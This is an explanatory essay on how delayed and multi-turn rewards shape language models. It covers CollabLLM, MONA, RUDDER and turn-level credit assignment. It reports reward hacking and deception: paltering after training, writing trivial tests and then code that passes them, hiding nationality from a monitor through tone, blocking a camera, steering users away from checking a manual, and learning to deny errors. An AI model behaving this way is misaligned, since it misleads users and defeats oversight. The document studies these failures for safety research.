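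The damage came from paltering as well as outright falsehoods. Paltering means misleading someone with statements that are literally true, for example by praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk. After training, it increased by 57.8% in the marketplace, about as much as unverified claims. It also became more harmful. With the other kinds of misleading language held constant, paltering in a conversation was associated with a utility 0.49 lower before training and 0.89 lower after. The exact figures are uncertain because an AI judge identified these kinds of language, and human raters agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict.

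Paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements, is a good argument for rating outcomes. A fact-checker would find nothing false in the conversation, but a customer who ends up with the wrong product is still dissatisfied. *Machine Bullshit* doesn't test this, because its before-and-after comparison covers only immediate feedback.

### Second thoughts from real users

Real conversations show a similar change of mind, with an important exception. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that could weaken people's own judgement. Anthropic describes three kinds, in which the chatbot distorts what users believe, what they value or what they do. Users rated these conversations more favourably than average.

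According to The Decoder, a news site about AI, satisfaction fell below average when there were signs that users had acted on distorted values or advice. One user wrote, "I should have listened to my own intuition". The drop didn't appear among users who had adopted false beliefs. A plausible explanation is that they hadn't discovered the error and so, unlike someone who regrets a message to a partner, had no reason to complain, even after acting on the belief.

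This limits what a company could achieve by asking for ratings later. The shoppers in the human study lowered their ratings because the researchers told every buyer whether the product had the feature. Without that information, many would probably have kept their first opinion. A reward computed from the real outcome would not depend on the user noticing that a feature was missing.

Sometimes users notice a problem immediately and say so. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses their next message as hindsight, without a simulator. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets something else, and complains. The method gives the model the complaint and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each token of its earlier answer. It treats tokens that become less likely as mistakes and trains the model to produce them less often. This feedback comes from real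 users and takes no extra work to collect, but it covers only what they say in the next turn. It would probably miss a customer who finds out at home that the television isn't 8K, since most would return it to the shop without telling the chatbot.

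## CollabLLM: scoring an answer by the rest of the conversation

The user's next message shows only what happens directly after an answer. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) simulates several more turns to look further ahead, and scores the answer by how the whole conversation goes.

CollabLLM criticises single-answer rewards for favouring a model that answers straight away over one that first asks what the user needs. Making models more truthful was not its main aim, but the two problems are related. A model that lacks some information can ask for it or guess, and a guess usually looks more helpful at the time.

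### The multiturn-aware reward

For each candidate answer, a second language model (GPT-4o-mini) plays the user and replies. The assistant and the simulated user continue for a few turns, and a scoring function rates the whole conversation. This is repeated with fresh continuations, and the average is the answer's reward:

MR(m | h, g) = average of R*(h, m, f | g) over simulated continuations f.

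Here m is the candidate answer, h is the conversation before it, f is one simulated continuation, and g is the user's goal, such as solving a particular mathematics problem. Wu and colleagues call MR the multiturn-aware reward. All candidates share the same h, so a difference in their average scores comes from the answers and what they led to. The method therefore doesn't need to split a conversation's score among its turns.

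The conversation score R* has three parts:

R* = S − min(λ · tokens, 1) + I.

S measures success at the task by comparing the final result with a reference solution. The second part penalizes length, since long conversations take up the user's time. In the code and mathematics tasks λ is 0.0005, so the penalty reaches its maximum of 1 at 2,000 tokens. I is another language model's rating, between 0 and 1, of how engaging and interactive the assistant was.

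As the formula stands, a correct solution to a mathematics problem adds 1, no more than the highest rating for interactivity. Suppose one conversation ends with the right answer after 1,500 tokens and gets 0.3 for interactivity, for a total of 1 − 0.75 + 0.3 = 0.55. Another ends with a wrong answer after 500 tokens and gets 0.9, for a total of 0 − 0.25 + 0.9 = 0.65, so training would favour the conversation with the wrong answer.

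### How far ahead the simulation looks

Simulating every conversation to its end would take a lot of computation, so Wu and colleagues limit the continuation to a window of w turns. They count everything within the window without discounting and ignore everything after it. They tried windows of one, two and three turns on a document-writing task. All three did better than rewarding only the immediate answer, and longer windows generally gave better documents and shorter conversations. They chose w = 2 to balance performance against computation, and averaged over three continuations per answer.

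Conversations in CollabLLM's training data average about five turns, but the score for the first answer usually covers only turns one to three, so a complaint in turn five doesn't affect it. The score is also noisy because it relies on only three simulated users. If one user in ten would notice an error within the scored turns, all three miss it 73% of the time. The score is still right when averaged over many answers.

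In one example from the CollabLLM paper, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words, without giving details. One response immediately gives code that also converts everything to lower case and drops common words, which the user hadn't asked for. The other first asks whether the user wants these steps. A model that rated immediate helpfulness scored the code higher. A score for task success alone gave both responses zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. With a window of two or three turns, the question scored much higher, because the simulated user's reply made a correct solution possible.

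### What happened to accuracy

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in several ways. These are the results for the version trained with DPO on conversations it generated during training, compared with the original model and with the same model prompted to ask questions:

| | Original model | Prompted to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: overlap with a reference article (BLEU score) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
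| Code: pass rate | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: correct final answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Mathematics: tokens per conversation | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |
| Mathematics: interactivity (0 to 100) | 44 | 46 | 60 |

Accuracy was measured in mathematics, where it rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, so about five in six conversations still ended with a wrong answer. The paper's average improvement of 18.5% counts this rise as a relative gain of 32%. With 200 problems, it means 33 correct answers instead of 25, a difference that could easily be chance. But all four trained versions beat both baselines on task performance in all three tasks, so some improvement seems likely.

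For this measure, the judge is instructed to assess only the last answer to the problem and ignore other exchanges, such as replies to follow-up questions. An assistant could make several false claims, withdraw them when the simulated user objects, and still get full marks for accuracy. The document score measures shared wording, so it is even less informative about truth.

A separate test comes closer to measuring honesty about missing information. Wu and colleagues took the model trained on code and asked it questions about short stories, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model. It also answered fewer of the clear questions directly, 72% instead of 90%, so some of the change is a general tendency to ask more.

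The researchers also recruited 201 people online to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". But nobody checked the documents for factual errors, and participants could invent a character for a personal statement, so there were often few facts to get wrong. The study is evidence that people liked working with CollabLLM, but it doesn't show whether they had more reason to trust it.

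### Comparing whole conversations

Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, collect one preference between two complete conversations instead of a score for each answer, because a single turn can be hard to judge before the rest is known. For example, whether asking the user a question is better than answering directly depends on the user's reply and on what the assistant does with it.

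They tested this on lessons between a simulated teacher and student, both played by small models with up to 3 billion parameters. Google's Gemini Ultra judged pairs of lessons. With the larger teacher model, it preferred RLHF on whole conversations to RLHF on single turns 82% of the time, compared with 55% for a teacher with 770 million parameters. A method that repeatedly compares the current model's conversations with each other did better still.

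One of Shani and colleagues' baselines resembles CollabLLM. It compares two answers by continuing the conversation from each and judging the results. In a comparison by a smaller judge, this baseline did about as well as judging the answers directly, and worse than training on whole conversations. Shani and colleagues suggest that such estimates go out of date because they describe how an earlier version of the model would have continued. CollabLLM's online training avoids this by using the current model in its simulations. It scored 16.5% in mathematics, compared with 15.5% for the version trained on conversations prepared in advance.

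The teaching experiment didn't measure whether the lessons were true. The judge's instructions emphasise clarity, enthusiasm and participation. In a second experiment, a simulated car dealer gets a reward equal to the sale price. A longer horizon helps the dealer plan a negotiation, but it also helps the dealer plan false claims about the car if they raise the price. Shani and colleagues didn't count false claims.

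REFUEL, the method that Gao and colleagues propose for long conversations, compares two futures from the same point. The current model writes two answers, y and y′, and continues the conversation from each to the end. A reward model scores the finished conversations as R and R′. Training then minimises

( (1/η) · [ log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − log(π(y′)/π_t(y′)) ] − (R − R′) )².

π_t is the current model, π is the updated one, and η sets the size of the update. The expression is zero when the odds of y relative to y′ have grown by a factor of exp(η(R − R′)). With η = 1, a final score that is higher by 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The difference R − R′ is a noisy measurement, since the user might have replied differently, but on average it equals the difference in expected return between the two answers. No separate model is needed to predict that return.

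Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a simulated user and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the original model. The trained model's win rate rose from 55% at the first turn to 59% at the fifth. The win rate of a version trained only on the last answers of existing conversations fell from 60% to 48%. These results again measure preferences, so they are weak evidence of whether the later answers contained fewer errors.

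Wu and colleagues say that earlier methods, including REFUEL, learn only correlations between answers and final outcomes, while CollabLLM simulates what each answer causes. This seems unfair to REFUEL, which also changes one answer and simulates what follows. In practice, CollabLLM differs mainly in that it stops the simulation after a few turns, averages over several simulated futures and uses a reference solution.

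### An error found next week

Even a window that reaches the last turn stops there, so none of these methods counts what happens after the conversation, such as the shop refusing to repair a phone three weeks later.

Errors that could be discovered sooner may also go unnoticed. In the document task, CollabLLM tells the simulated user that users who know little about a task "might not notice incorrect statements". That is realistic, but a user who doesn't notice an error never reports it. A wrong final answer still loses points if there is a reference solution. Most questions people ask a chatbot have no reference solution, so the score would consist only of length and interactivity.

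Such a score could even favour errors that are hard to spot. If a complaint and a correction take 400 tokens, they lower the score by 0.2 at λ = 0.0005, while an error that the user misses doesn't lower it. A simulated user who knew the facts and checked them would help, as hindsight simulation does for purchases, but only with errors that the simulator can detect.

### How a longer horizon can reward steering

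One argument against looking further ahead is that the assistant can gain by influencing later ratings when they count towards the reward for an earlier answer.

As an invented example, suppose an assistant has two turns. In the second, the user will ask something it doesn't know. If the user checks the manual, a made-up answer fails and the best option is to admit ignorance, which earns an approval of 0.2. If the user doesn't check, a made-up answer earns 1. In the first turn, the assistant can give a plain answer for an approval of 0.5, or add that the manual is out of date and not worth reading, which earns 0.4 because it is slightly off topic. The two plans are worth

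0.5 + 0.2γ and 0.4 + γ.

The plain answer scores higher when γ = 0. An answer that discourages the user from checking scores higher once γ is above 0.125, and about twice as high at γ = 0.99.

This is a case of reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes single-step hacks from multi-step hacks, in which at least two steps are necessary and none is enough alone. Here the remark about the manual earns no extra reward by itself, and the made-up answer fails without it. Multi-step hacks are harder to detect because each step can look harmless and an early step can disable a later check.

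It isn't certain that longer horizons make chatbots more manipulative in practice. Williams and colleagues found that longer episodes didn't make their chatbots significantly more harmful. Wu and colleagues report no test for steering.

### MONA: short optimisation, long foresight

The method that Farquhar and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind is called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA. Training looks only one step ahead, and an overseer supplies the foresight. At each step, the agent learns to choose the action a that maximises

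r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where s is the situation, r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. No reward from a later step enters the sum, so γ is 0. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that the overseer considers useful.

Knox and colleagues suggested that ordinary RLHF may already work like this, if people judge answers by the results they expect. MONA does this by design, and also requires that approval not depend on what actually happens after the action. In the example with the manual, the overseer would rate the remark about the manual on its merits, and the higher approval for the made-up answer one turn later would not raise that rating.

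Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a Gemini model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. The first step is rewarded for correct tests, whether or not they cover the problem well, and the second for passing them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivial tests, such as tests that all expect the same output, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better. The two methods differed only in whether the reward for the code also affected the training of the test-writing step.

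Trivial tests are also correct, so it's less obvious why the MONA model didn't write them anyway. Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, asked Lindner, one of the researchers, about this. He said the language model rating the tests probably rated thorough ones slightly higher, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The researchers hadn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. MONA removed the incentive to write easy tests, but the good result probably also depended on the rater giving thorough tests higher scores.

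In the second setting, a model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the rewritten text. By design, nationality predicts the correct decision every time in the data, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and its decisions were almost always correct. The MONA model decided correctly about 70% of the time, the best possible without using nationality.

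The third setting is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects this, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original researchers' data, that an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning used this trick 91.5% of the time. An agent trained with MONA and perfect approval never used it and completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

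In the grid, the agent can also use a horizon in between, optimising over the next few steps and relying on approval for everything beyond them. Longer horizons made the agent more likely to block the camera, but when the approval was noisy, it needed a somewhat longer horizon to complete the task at all. The best horizon therefore depends on how good the overseer's foresight is.

### Simulated outcomes bring the hack back

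In a variant of the loan experiment that is relevant to CollabLLM, Farquhar and colleagues passed the rewritten application to a fixed copy of the decision model and used its decision as approval, instead of asking a rater to judge the application. Training still optimized only one step ahead, but the hidden signals returned. The model learned to word the application so that the fixed copy would make the decision that nationality predicted.

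CollabLLM also rewards an answer by simulating what follows. Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by safety, and letting the agent itself finish the task in a simulator is the second least safe. With a perfect simulator, this method creates much the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning. For example, CollabLLM gives a higher reward for telling the simulated user not to read the manual if that makes the rest of the conversation go more smoothly.

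The researchers make a similar objection to the hindsight feedback of Liang and colleagues. They prefer an overseer who predicts how useful an action will be without seeing the outcome. This protects against steering the outcome, but the overseer then lacks the information that exposed the shopping assistant's false claims.

### What the overseer doesn't foresee

MONA doesn't solve the problem of false answers that please people immediately. Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example of a single-step hack that it cannot fix. They also didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because it may reduce performance and they thought better monitoring was enough for the time being.

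When a false answer causes harm later, MONA depends on the overseer's forecast of that harm, just as RLHF depends on the evaluators' forecasts if they judge by regret. An overseer who believes the false answer expects no harm and approves it. With γ set to 0, the later refusal then can't correct the mistake, even if someone records the refusal.

Harmful plans that take several steps can also get past the overseer. Filan describes an objection from the researcher Richard Ngo, using the example of an AI that writes a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph and approves it because the finished book seems likely to sell well, without realising that the book will be propaganda. The agent never has to look ahead, because the overseer wrongly predicts where the plan leads and rewards its first step.

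Lindner's general defence is that a hack is rewarded only if its first step looks at least as good to the overseer as an honest one, and that the first steps of hacks usually look strange. This is convincing for blocking a camera but less so for conversation, where advice not to bother with a manual can sound ordinary. In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah accept that there are "no guarantees", since the path to a harmful result might look best to people at every step.

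The overseer can get help, because approval is only needed during training and can take much longer than a user would wait for an answer. The researchers suggest forecasting exercises, teams that investigate the likely consequences, and prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. But an accurate market can still give the wrong signal. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and bid up the approval, without anyone telling the overseer why.

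Replacing the overseer with a trained model is harder than the results with perfect approval suggest. Heath tried this in the grid, using one model to predict intended behaviour and another to predict blocking the camera. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Training lasted only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the agent may not have learned enough. For the same reason, the absence of hacking is weak evidence that the method prevents it.

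A compromise from the discussion under the blog post is to let the overseer see the immediate result of each action before rating it. For a chatbot, that could be the user's next message. The overseer would then see an immediate complaint, but would still have to predict the refused repair.

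## RUDDER: moving a late reward back to the action that caused it

MONA leaves later rewards out of training and relies on an overseer to foresee them. Another approach is to wait for the late reward and then work out which earlier action caused it, a task known as credit assignment. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) does this without discounting or a human forecast. It trains a model on finished episodes to predict how an episode will end, then rewards each action according to how much it changes that prediction.

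### Why γ = 1 is not enough

Setting γ to 1 gives a late penalty its full weight, but the learner still has to find a policy that avoids it. Both standard ways of estimating returns get worse as the delay grows.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning updates the estimate for each action using the estimate for the next one. If a penalty comes at the end of an episode, the first episode changes only the estimate for the last action, the second can change the one before it, and so on. Each update moves an estimate only a fraction α, the learning rate, of the way to its target. Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that if all estimates start at zero, the first correction to the estimate for an action i steps before the last one is α^(i+1) times the final reward. At α = 0.1, the first correction for an action five steps before the last one is one millionth of the reward. Later corrections are larger,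 but the learner needs many episodes to accumulate them.

Eligibility traces, a common remedy, send the correction back along the whole episode at once, but multiply it by γλ at every step, where λ is usually below 1. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.9, an action 18 steps before the reward gets 15% of the correction, and an action 100 steps before gets 0.003%. So even without discounting, a late penalty only weakly corrects the action that caused it.

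Monte Carlo learning instead averages the returns that followed an action. It doesn't pass rewards back step by step, but each return also depends on everything else that happened later. For example, if a 50-turn conversation contains a false claim in turn 3, its rating also depends on the other 49 answers.

One of the paper's experiments isolates this problem. An agent chooses between two branches and then wanders at random, and every place it visits adds a fixed amount to a reward given at the end. Only the first choice matters. As the delay grew from 10 to 35 steps, the number of episodes needed rose from about 10,900 to about 50,500 for Monte Carlo learning, and from 66,000 to 383,000 for a TD method. RUDDER needed between 3,000 and 4,200 at every delay.

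### Paying each action the change in the prediction

RUDDER stands for "return decomposition for delayed rewards". Return decomposition means predicting the final return and splitting it among the actions that produced it, which RUDDER does in three steps.

First, a long short-term memory (LSTM) network learns from finished episodes to predict the final return. An LSTM reads a sequence one step at a time and can store what it has read. After every step t, it makes a prediction ĝ(t) from everything that has happened so far.

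Second, each action gets the change in the prediction as its reward:

new reward at step t = ĝ(t) − ĝ(t−1), where the prediction before the first step counts as 0.

Third, a correction at the end makes up for any error in the last prediction:

correction = actual return − ĝ(T), where T is the last step.

The new rewards add up to ĝ(T) because every prediction except the last cancels out. Adding the correction makes the total equal the actual return.

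Late events can make early ones unnecessary for the prediction. Suppose an agent has to pick up a key to open a door at the end. If every later situation shows that the agent has the key, the network can predict success from the last situation alone, and never learns to react when the agent picks the key up. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this problem "explaining away". They solve it by giving the network the differences between successive situations. The key then appears only at the step where the agent takes it, so the network has to remember that step, and its prediction changes there.

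### Why the best policies stay the same

The redistribution leaves each episode's total reward unchanged, so every policy keeps its expected return and the best policies are still the best. This is true even if the predictions are terrible, because the correction compensates for their errors.

RUDDER assumes undiscounted rewards (γ = 1) and episodes that end. At γ = 0.9, moving a penalty ten steps earlier would make it count 2.9 times as much, which could change which policy is best.

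The guarantee also means that redistribution can't make honesty optimal where it wasn't before. If users discover so few false answers that making something up has the higher expected return, RUDDER only helps the assistant learn sooner to make things up.

The same applies to steering. In the earlier example of the assistant that discourages the user from reading the manual, the plain answer leads to a total reward of 0.7 at γ = 1, and the remark about the manual leads to 1.4. With an accurate predictor, the remark would immediately receive 0.7 more than the plain answer, so the trick's advantage would appear after one step instead of two. That makes the trick easier to learn, but perhaps also easier to detect, since a monitor could look for odd remarks with unusually high rewards.

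### Zero expected future reward

Suppose each prediction is exactly the average return of all episodes that begin the same way. The prediction may rise or fall at the next step, but its expected change is zero, because it already includes any change that could be foreseen. So once an action has received its reward, the expected sum of all later rewards is zero. Some later rewards may be large, but the actions taken so far don't change their average.

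Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that a redistribution has this property exactly when each action's expected reward equals the change in expected return since the previous action. An action's value is then its average immediate reward, so the learner no longer has to pass reward information back through time or add up noisy future rewards.

This turns the task into a contextual bandit, as in ordinary RLHF, but the forecast comes from a model trained on how earlier episodes ended rather than from a human evaluator.

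The property holds only for the policy that the predictions describe, so the predictor must be updated as training changes the policy. If its predictions are inaccurate, some expected reward remains in the future, and the learner has to estimate it or keep adding up later rewards.

### A cost at step 2 and a payoff at step 20

In the Trace-Back experiment, the immediate reward favors one opening and the delayed reward favors another. An agent makes 20 moves on a 15-by-15 grid. If it goes up on the first move and right on the second, it loses 50 at step 2 and gains 150 at step 20, for a total of 100. Any other opening gains 50 at step 2 and nothing later. After the second move, the agent moves at random and its moves don't affect the return.

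Enough discounting would reverse the preference. Discounted to step 2, the better opening is worth −50 + 150γ¹⁸, which exceeds the alternative's 50 only if γ is above about 0.978. At γ = 0.95 it is worth about 10, a fifth of the alternative. The 0.978 threshold corresponds to an effective horizon of about 45 steps, although the payoff comes only 18 steps after the loss.

Redistribution removes the conflict between the two rewards. If the agent chooses at random among four directions, its average return after going up is 62.5. Going right raises this to 100, and any other move lowers it to 50. With exact predictions, the agent therefore receives +37.5 on the second move for going right and −12.5 for any other direction, instead of the original −50 and +50.

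Arjona-Medina and colleagues varied the episode length and counted how many episodes each method needed to reach 90% of the best return. Q(λ) is a TD method with eligibility traces.

| Episode length in steps | RUDDER | Q(λ) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 996 | 14,720 | 15 |
| 10 | 1,186 | 44,017 | 37 |
| 20 | 1,049 | 186,874 | 178 |

The paper describes RUDDER as exponentially faster, but in these figures the time that Q(λ) needs grows roughly with the square of the delay. The experiment also leaves out Monte Carlo learning, which the paper says would solve this task very fast, because the return depends only on the first two moves and has no noise. The results are good evidence that TD methods learn slowly when delays are long, but they don't show that RUDDER beats every alternative.

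### Atari games and other tests

The researchers compared PPO with and without RUDDER on 52 Atari games, using three training runs per game. With RUDDER, the agent learned faster on 32 games and had a higher final score on 29. The second result is weak, since a fair coin would land heads at least 29 times in 52 tosses about a quarter of the time.

The gains were clearer on four games that the researchers selected for their delayed rewards. The final score rose from 56 to 192 in Bowling, from 616 to 1,827 in Solaris, from 820 to 1,350 in Venture and from 1,616 to 4,770 in Seaquest. In Bowling, the points arrive only after the turn ends, and RUDDER moved them to the actions that steered the ball. Scores fell sharply in other games, such as Gopher, from about 103,000 to 23,000.

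Most of the failures came from the prediction network. It learned slowly in Breakout, missed early actions through explaining away in Double Dunk, and gave rewards to irrelevant actions in Hero. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that RUDDER may not help when rewards are not delayed, because training the network takes extra time, and that LSTMs have trouble with very long sequences. For Atari, they cut the games into pieces of about 500 steps. Credit for a reward further away than that could reach an action only through an ordinary value estimate, which RUDDER was meant to replace.

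In *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023) also argue that RUDDER focuses on predicting the total return accurately, with too little emphasis on how it splits that total. Their method cuts each episode at random points and trains a model so that its scores for the two parts add up to the return. Each cut gives the model another example of how to divide the same return.

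*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) compared RUDDER with a method that directly tests which parts of a situation depend on the agent's actions. In the task, a decision about whether to repair a watch determines a return 50 steps later. Over 20 runs, RUDDER needed 3,327 episodes on average and the other method needed 1,532. The other method's test works when a few fully visible numbers describe the whole situation, which is never true of a conversation.

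### A false claim in turn 3

In an invented example, RUDDER is applied to a shop's chatbot. Each step is one turn, and the customer gives a single rating at the end of the conversation. In turn 3, the chatbot falsely says that the warranty covers water damage. By turn 5, the customer has read the warranty and objects. The chatbot admits the error, and the customer gives a rating of −1.

The table compares two prediction models, one that recognises the false claim as a problem in turn 3 and one that doesn't.

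| Turn | What the chatbot does | Prediction if recognised | Reward if recognised | Prediction if not recognised | Reward if not recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks which phone it is | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | Explains the repair service | 0.6 | +0.1 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| 3 | Makes the false claim | −0.4 | −1.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | Gives the opening hours | −0.3 | +0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 5 | Admits the error | −1.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 | −1.6 |
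| Total | | | −1.0 | | −1.0 |

The first model puts a penalty of 1 on the false claim, and the useful answers before and after it keep small positive rewards. Without redistribution, a method such as GRPO would apply the rating of −1 equally to all five turns.

The second model gives the false claim no penalty and puts −1.6 on the turn in which the customer discovered it. If the learning algorithm adds up all rewards from turn 3 onward, it gets −1.6 with either model. It therefore still penalizes the claim under the second model, but with all the delay and noise that redistribution was meant to remove. If the algorithm assumes that future rewards average zero and uses only the immediate one, it doesn't penalize the claim under the second model.

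The penalty may also discourage the admission in turn 5. If an algorithm compares several replies to the same objection, all of them would carry the penalty, so the penalty wouldn't discourage honesty in particular. An algorithm that compares the fifth turns of different conversations would make the admission less likely, and the chatbot might learn to deny its errors.

A good predictor also helps with errors that only some users discover. Suppose half of the conversations with such a claim end at −1, and the other half, where the user doesn't notice the error, end at 0.6. An accurate prediction falls from 0.6 before the claim to −0.2 after it, so the claim gets a penalty of 0.8 every time, even when the user never finds out. This consistent penalty is much easier to learn from than a larger one that appears in only some conversations.

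### What the predictor has to know

Explaining away can happen here too. The customer's objection in turn 5 is enough to predict the low rating, so a network trained only on its final prediction need not change its prediction in turn 3. In the Atari experiments, RUDDER also trained the network on its predictions at every earlier step, with a tenth of the weight given to the final one, which pushes it to change its prediction as early as it can.

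But a true statement about a warranty can read exactly like a false one. Suppose the predictor's only input is the conversation, 80% of such statements are true and lead to a rating of 0.6, and the other 20% are false and lead to −1. Its best prediction after any such statement is 0.28, so true and false statements both get a penalty of 0.32. Training would then discourage the chatbot from talking about warranties. Giving the predictor the warranty terms during training would let it distinguish true statements from false ones.

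Without such information, even a perfect analysis of the logs can fail. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) proves that text, actions and outcomes may not be enough to determine whether an action helped or hurt. In an invented example with the same structure, an assistant has identical conversations with all its customers, but recommends headset A to half of them and headset B to the rest, based on account data missing from the log. Every customer is satisfied. It may be that A suits everyone and B suits only those who got it, or that B suits everyone and A suits only those who got it. These two cases call for opposite credit but produce the same log.

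The solution is to return to the exact situation before the recommendation, try both headsets, and continue under the same conditions. Zhang shows that the average difference in outcome is then an unbiased measure of what the choice contributed. CollabLLM and REFUEL do something close to this with simulated users, but a shop can't replay a conversation with a real customer. Zhang therefore treats the output of learned predictors as a proxy for credit until someone has checked it against such an experiment. The same applies to RUDDER's rewards, because an event can change a prediction without causing the outcome.

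### Credit for search agents in 2026

Research on credit assignment has become more active because language models now work on tasks with dozens of turns and often get a single reward at the end. Zhang's survey covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026 and classifies 56 of them as core methods. Of these, 21 deal with reasoning in a single answer, 31 wholly or partly with agents, and 4 with several agents working together. Zhang examined a subset of 42 in full, and 32 of those methods respond explicitly to the difficulty of checking intermediate steps.

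Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, replace RUDDER's learned predictor with a fixed language model and the known correct answer. Their agent answers hard questions by searching for documents, opening them and looking for passages. After every tool call, the fixed model reads everything the agent has found and calculates how probable the correct answer now is. The distance still to go is

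d = 0.1 − (average log-probability of the words or word pieces in the correct answer),

and a tool call that changes the distance from d to d′ earns log(d/d′). Halving the distance earns 0.69, whether it falls from 4 to 2 or from 2 to 1. A search that finds nothing new earns 0, and a misleading one earns a negative reward. As in RUDDER, the intermediate values cancel when these rewards are added up, so an agent can't increase the total with pointless searches.

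Some actions help only later, such as a search that finds a link the agent opens on the next turn. TRACE rewards each tool call with a weighted average of its own gain and the gains of the next two calls, using a discount factor of 0.8 per call. The search gets 41% of its own gain, 33% of the gain from opening the page and 26% of the gain from the call after that. This short horizon applies only to these extra rewards. Every turn still shares in the undiscounted reward for the final answer.

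The length of the look-ahead affects accuracy. Without any of these extra rewards, a model with 4 billion parameters answered 30.0% of questions correctly on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches in a fixed collection of documents. The score rose to 35.6% with the chosen look-ahead but fell to 28.9% with the longest one tested. Tao and colleagues suggest that a long look-ahead adds noise from turns that have little to do with the action. Most of these results come from single training runs, so small differences are weak evidence.

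*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lets the model itself propose which turns deserve credit. When its working text gets too long, the model writes a summary and cites the earlier turns that contained important evidence. In successful attempts, the cited turns get extra credit. A model could exploit this by citing everything, so the method compares several attempts at the same question. A turn gets the largest bonus if at least two successful attempts cite a similar turn and no failed attempt does. If attempts of both kinds cite it, it gets no bonus. If at least two failed attempts cite it and no successful one does, it gets an extra penalty.

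Removing the penalty for repeated failures lowered the full method's score on BrowseComp-Plus from 47.0% to 34.9% with a model of 32 billion parameters. Without the penalty, the smaller model kept searching and didn't learn to settle on an answer. A training method that also writes summaries but gives all turns the same credit reached 36.9%. The test had only 83 questions, so the full method's lead of 5.6 points over the best competing method amounts to fewer than five questions, averaged over three runs.

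Comparing attempts in this way could in principle catch a false claim that misleads an agent, if the agent cites the turn where the claim first appeared. The comparison requires several attempts at the same question with known results, which are easy to produce for search questions but not for conversations with real people.

### Splitting the score of a conversation

A chatbot that gets one rating per conversation has RUDDER's problem in its plainest form. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, split such a score among the chatbot's turns. Their method, ITPO, trains a second copy of the language model as a scorer. The score of a turn is

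β · log( probability of the turn under the scorer / probability under the original model ),

where β is a constant. Training adjusts the scorer until the sum over all turns predicts how well the conversation went, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody has to label individual turns. Scores for single words were erratic during training, but their sums over whole turns settled quickly.

A second version, Norm-ITPO, uses these scores only to divide the final result. With turn scores s₁, s₂ and so on, turn k receives

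R · exp(sₖ/η) / Σ exp(sⱼ/η),

where R is the result of the conversation and η controls how unequal the shares are. For example, if η = 1, R = 0.8 and three turns have scores of 2, 1 and 0, they receive 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07.

Wang and colleagues used simulated users on three tasks. Two of them, mathematics and document writing, come from CollabLLM, and in the third the model questions a patient, makes a diagnosis and recommends treatment. These are the results for a model with 3 billion parameters, trained with an algorithm that compares several conversations from the same starting point:

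| | One reward for all turns | Random split | ITPO | Norm-ITPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: correct answers | 29.1% | 30.0% | 29.1% | 32.5% |
| Documents: overlap with a reference text (BLEU score) | 37.4 | 37.8 | 44.6 | 44.8 |
| Medicine: judge's score (0 to 100) | 65.1 | 63.2 | 68.4 | 69.2 |

The random-split control did about as well as the undivided reward, so Norm-ITPO's gains probably come from where it puts the credit. Three human experts picked the best and worst turn in each of 32 conversations. Norm-ITPO matched 48 of their 64 choices and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro matched 58, while 16 matches would be expected by chance.

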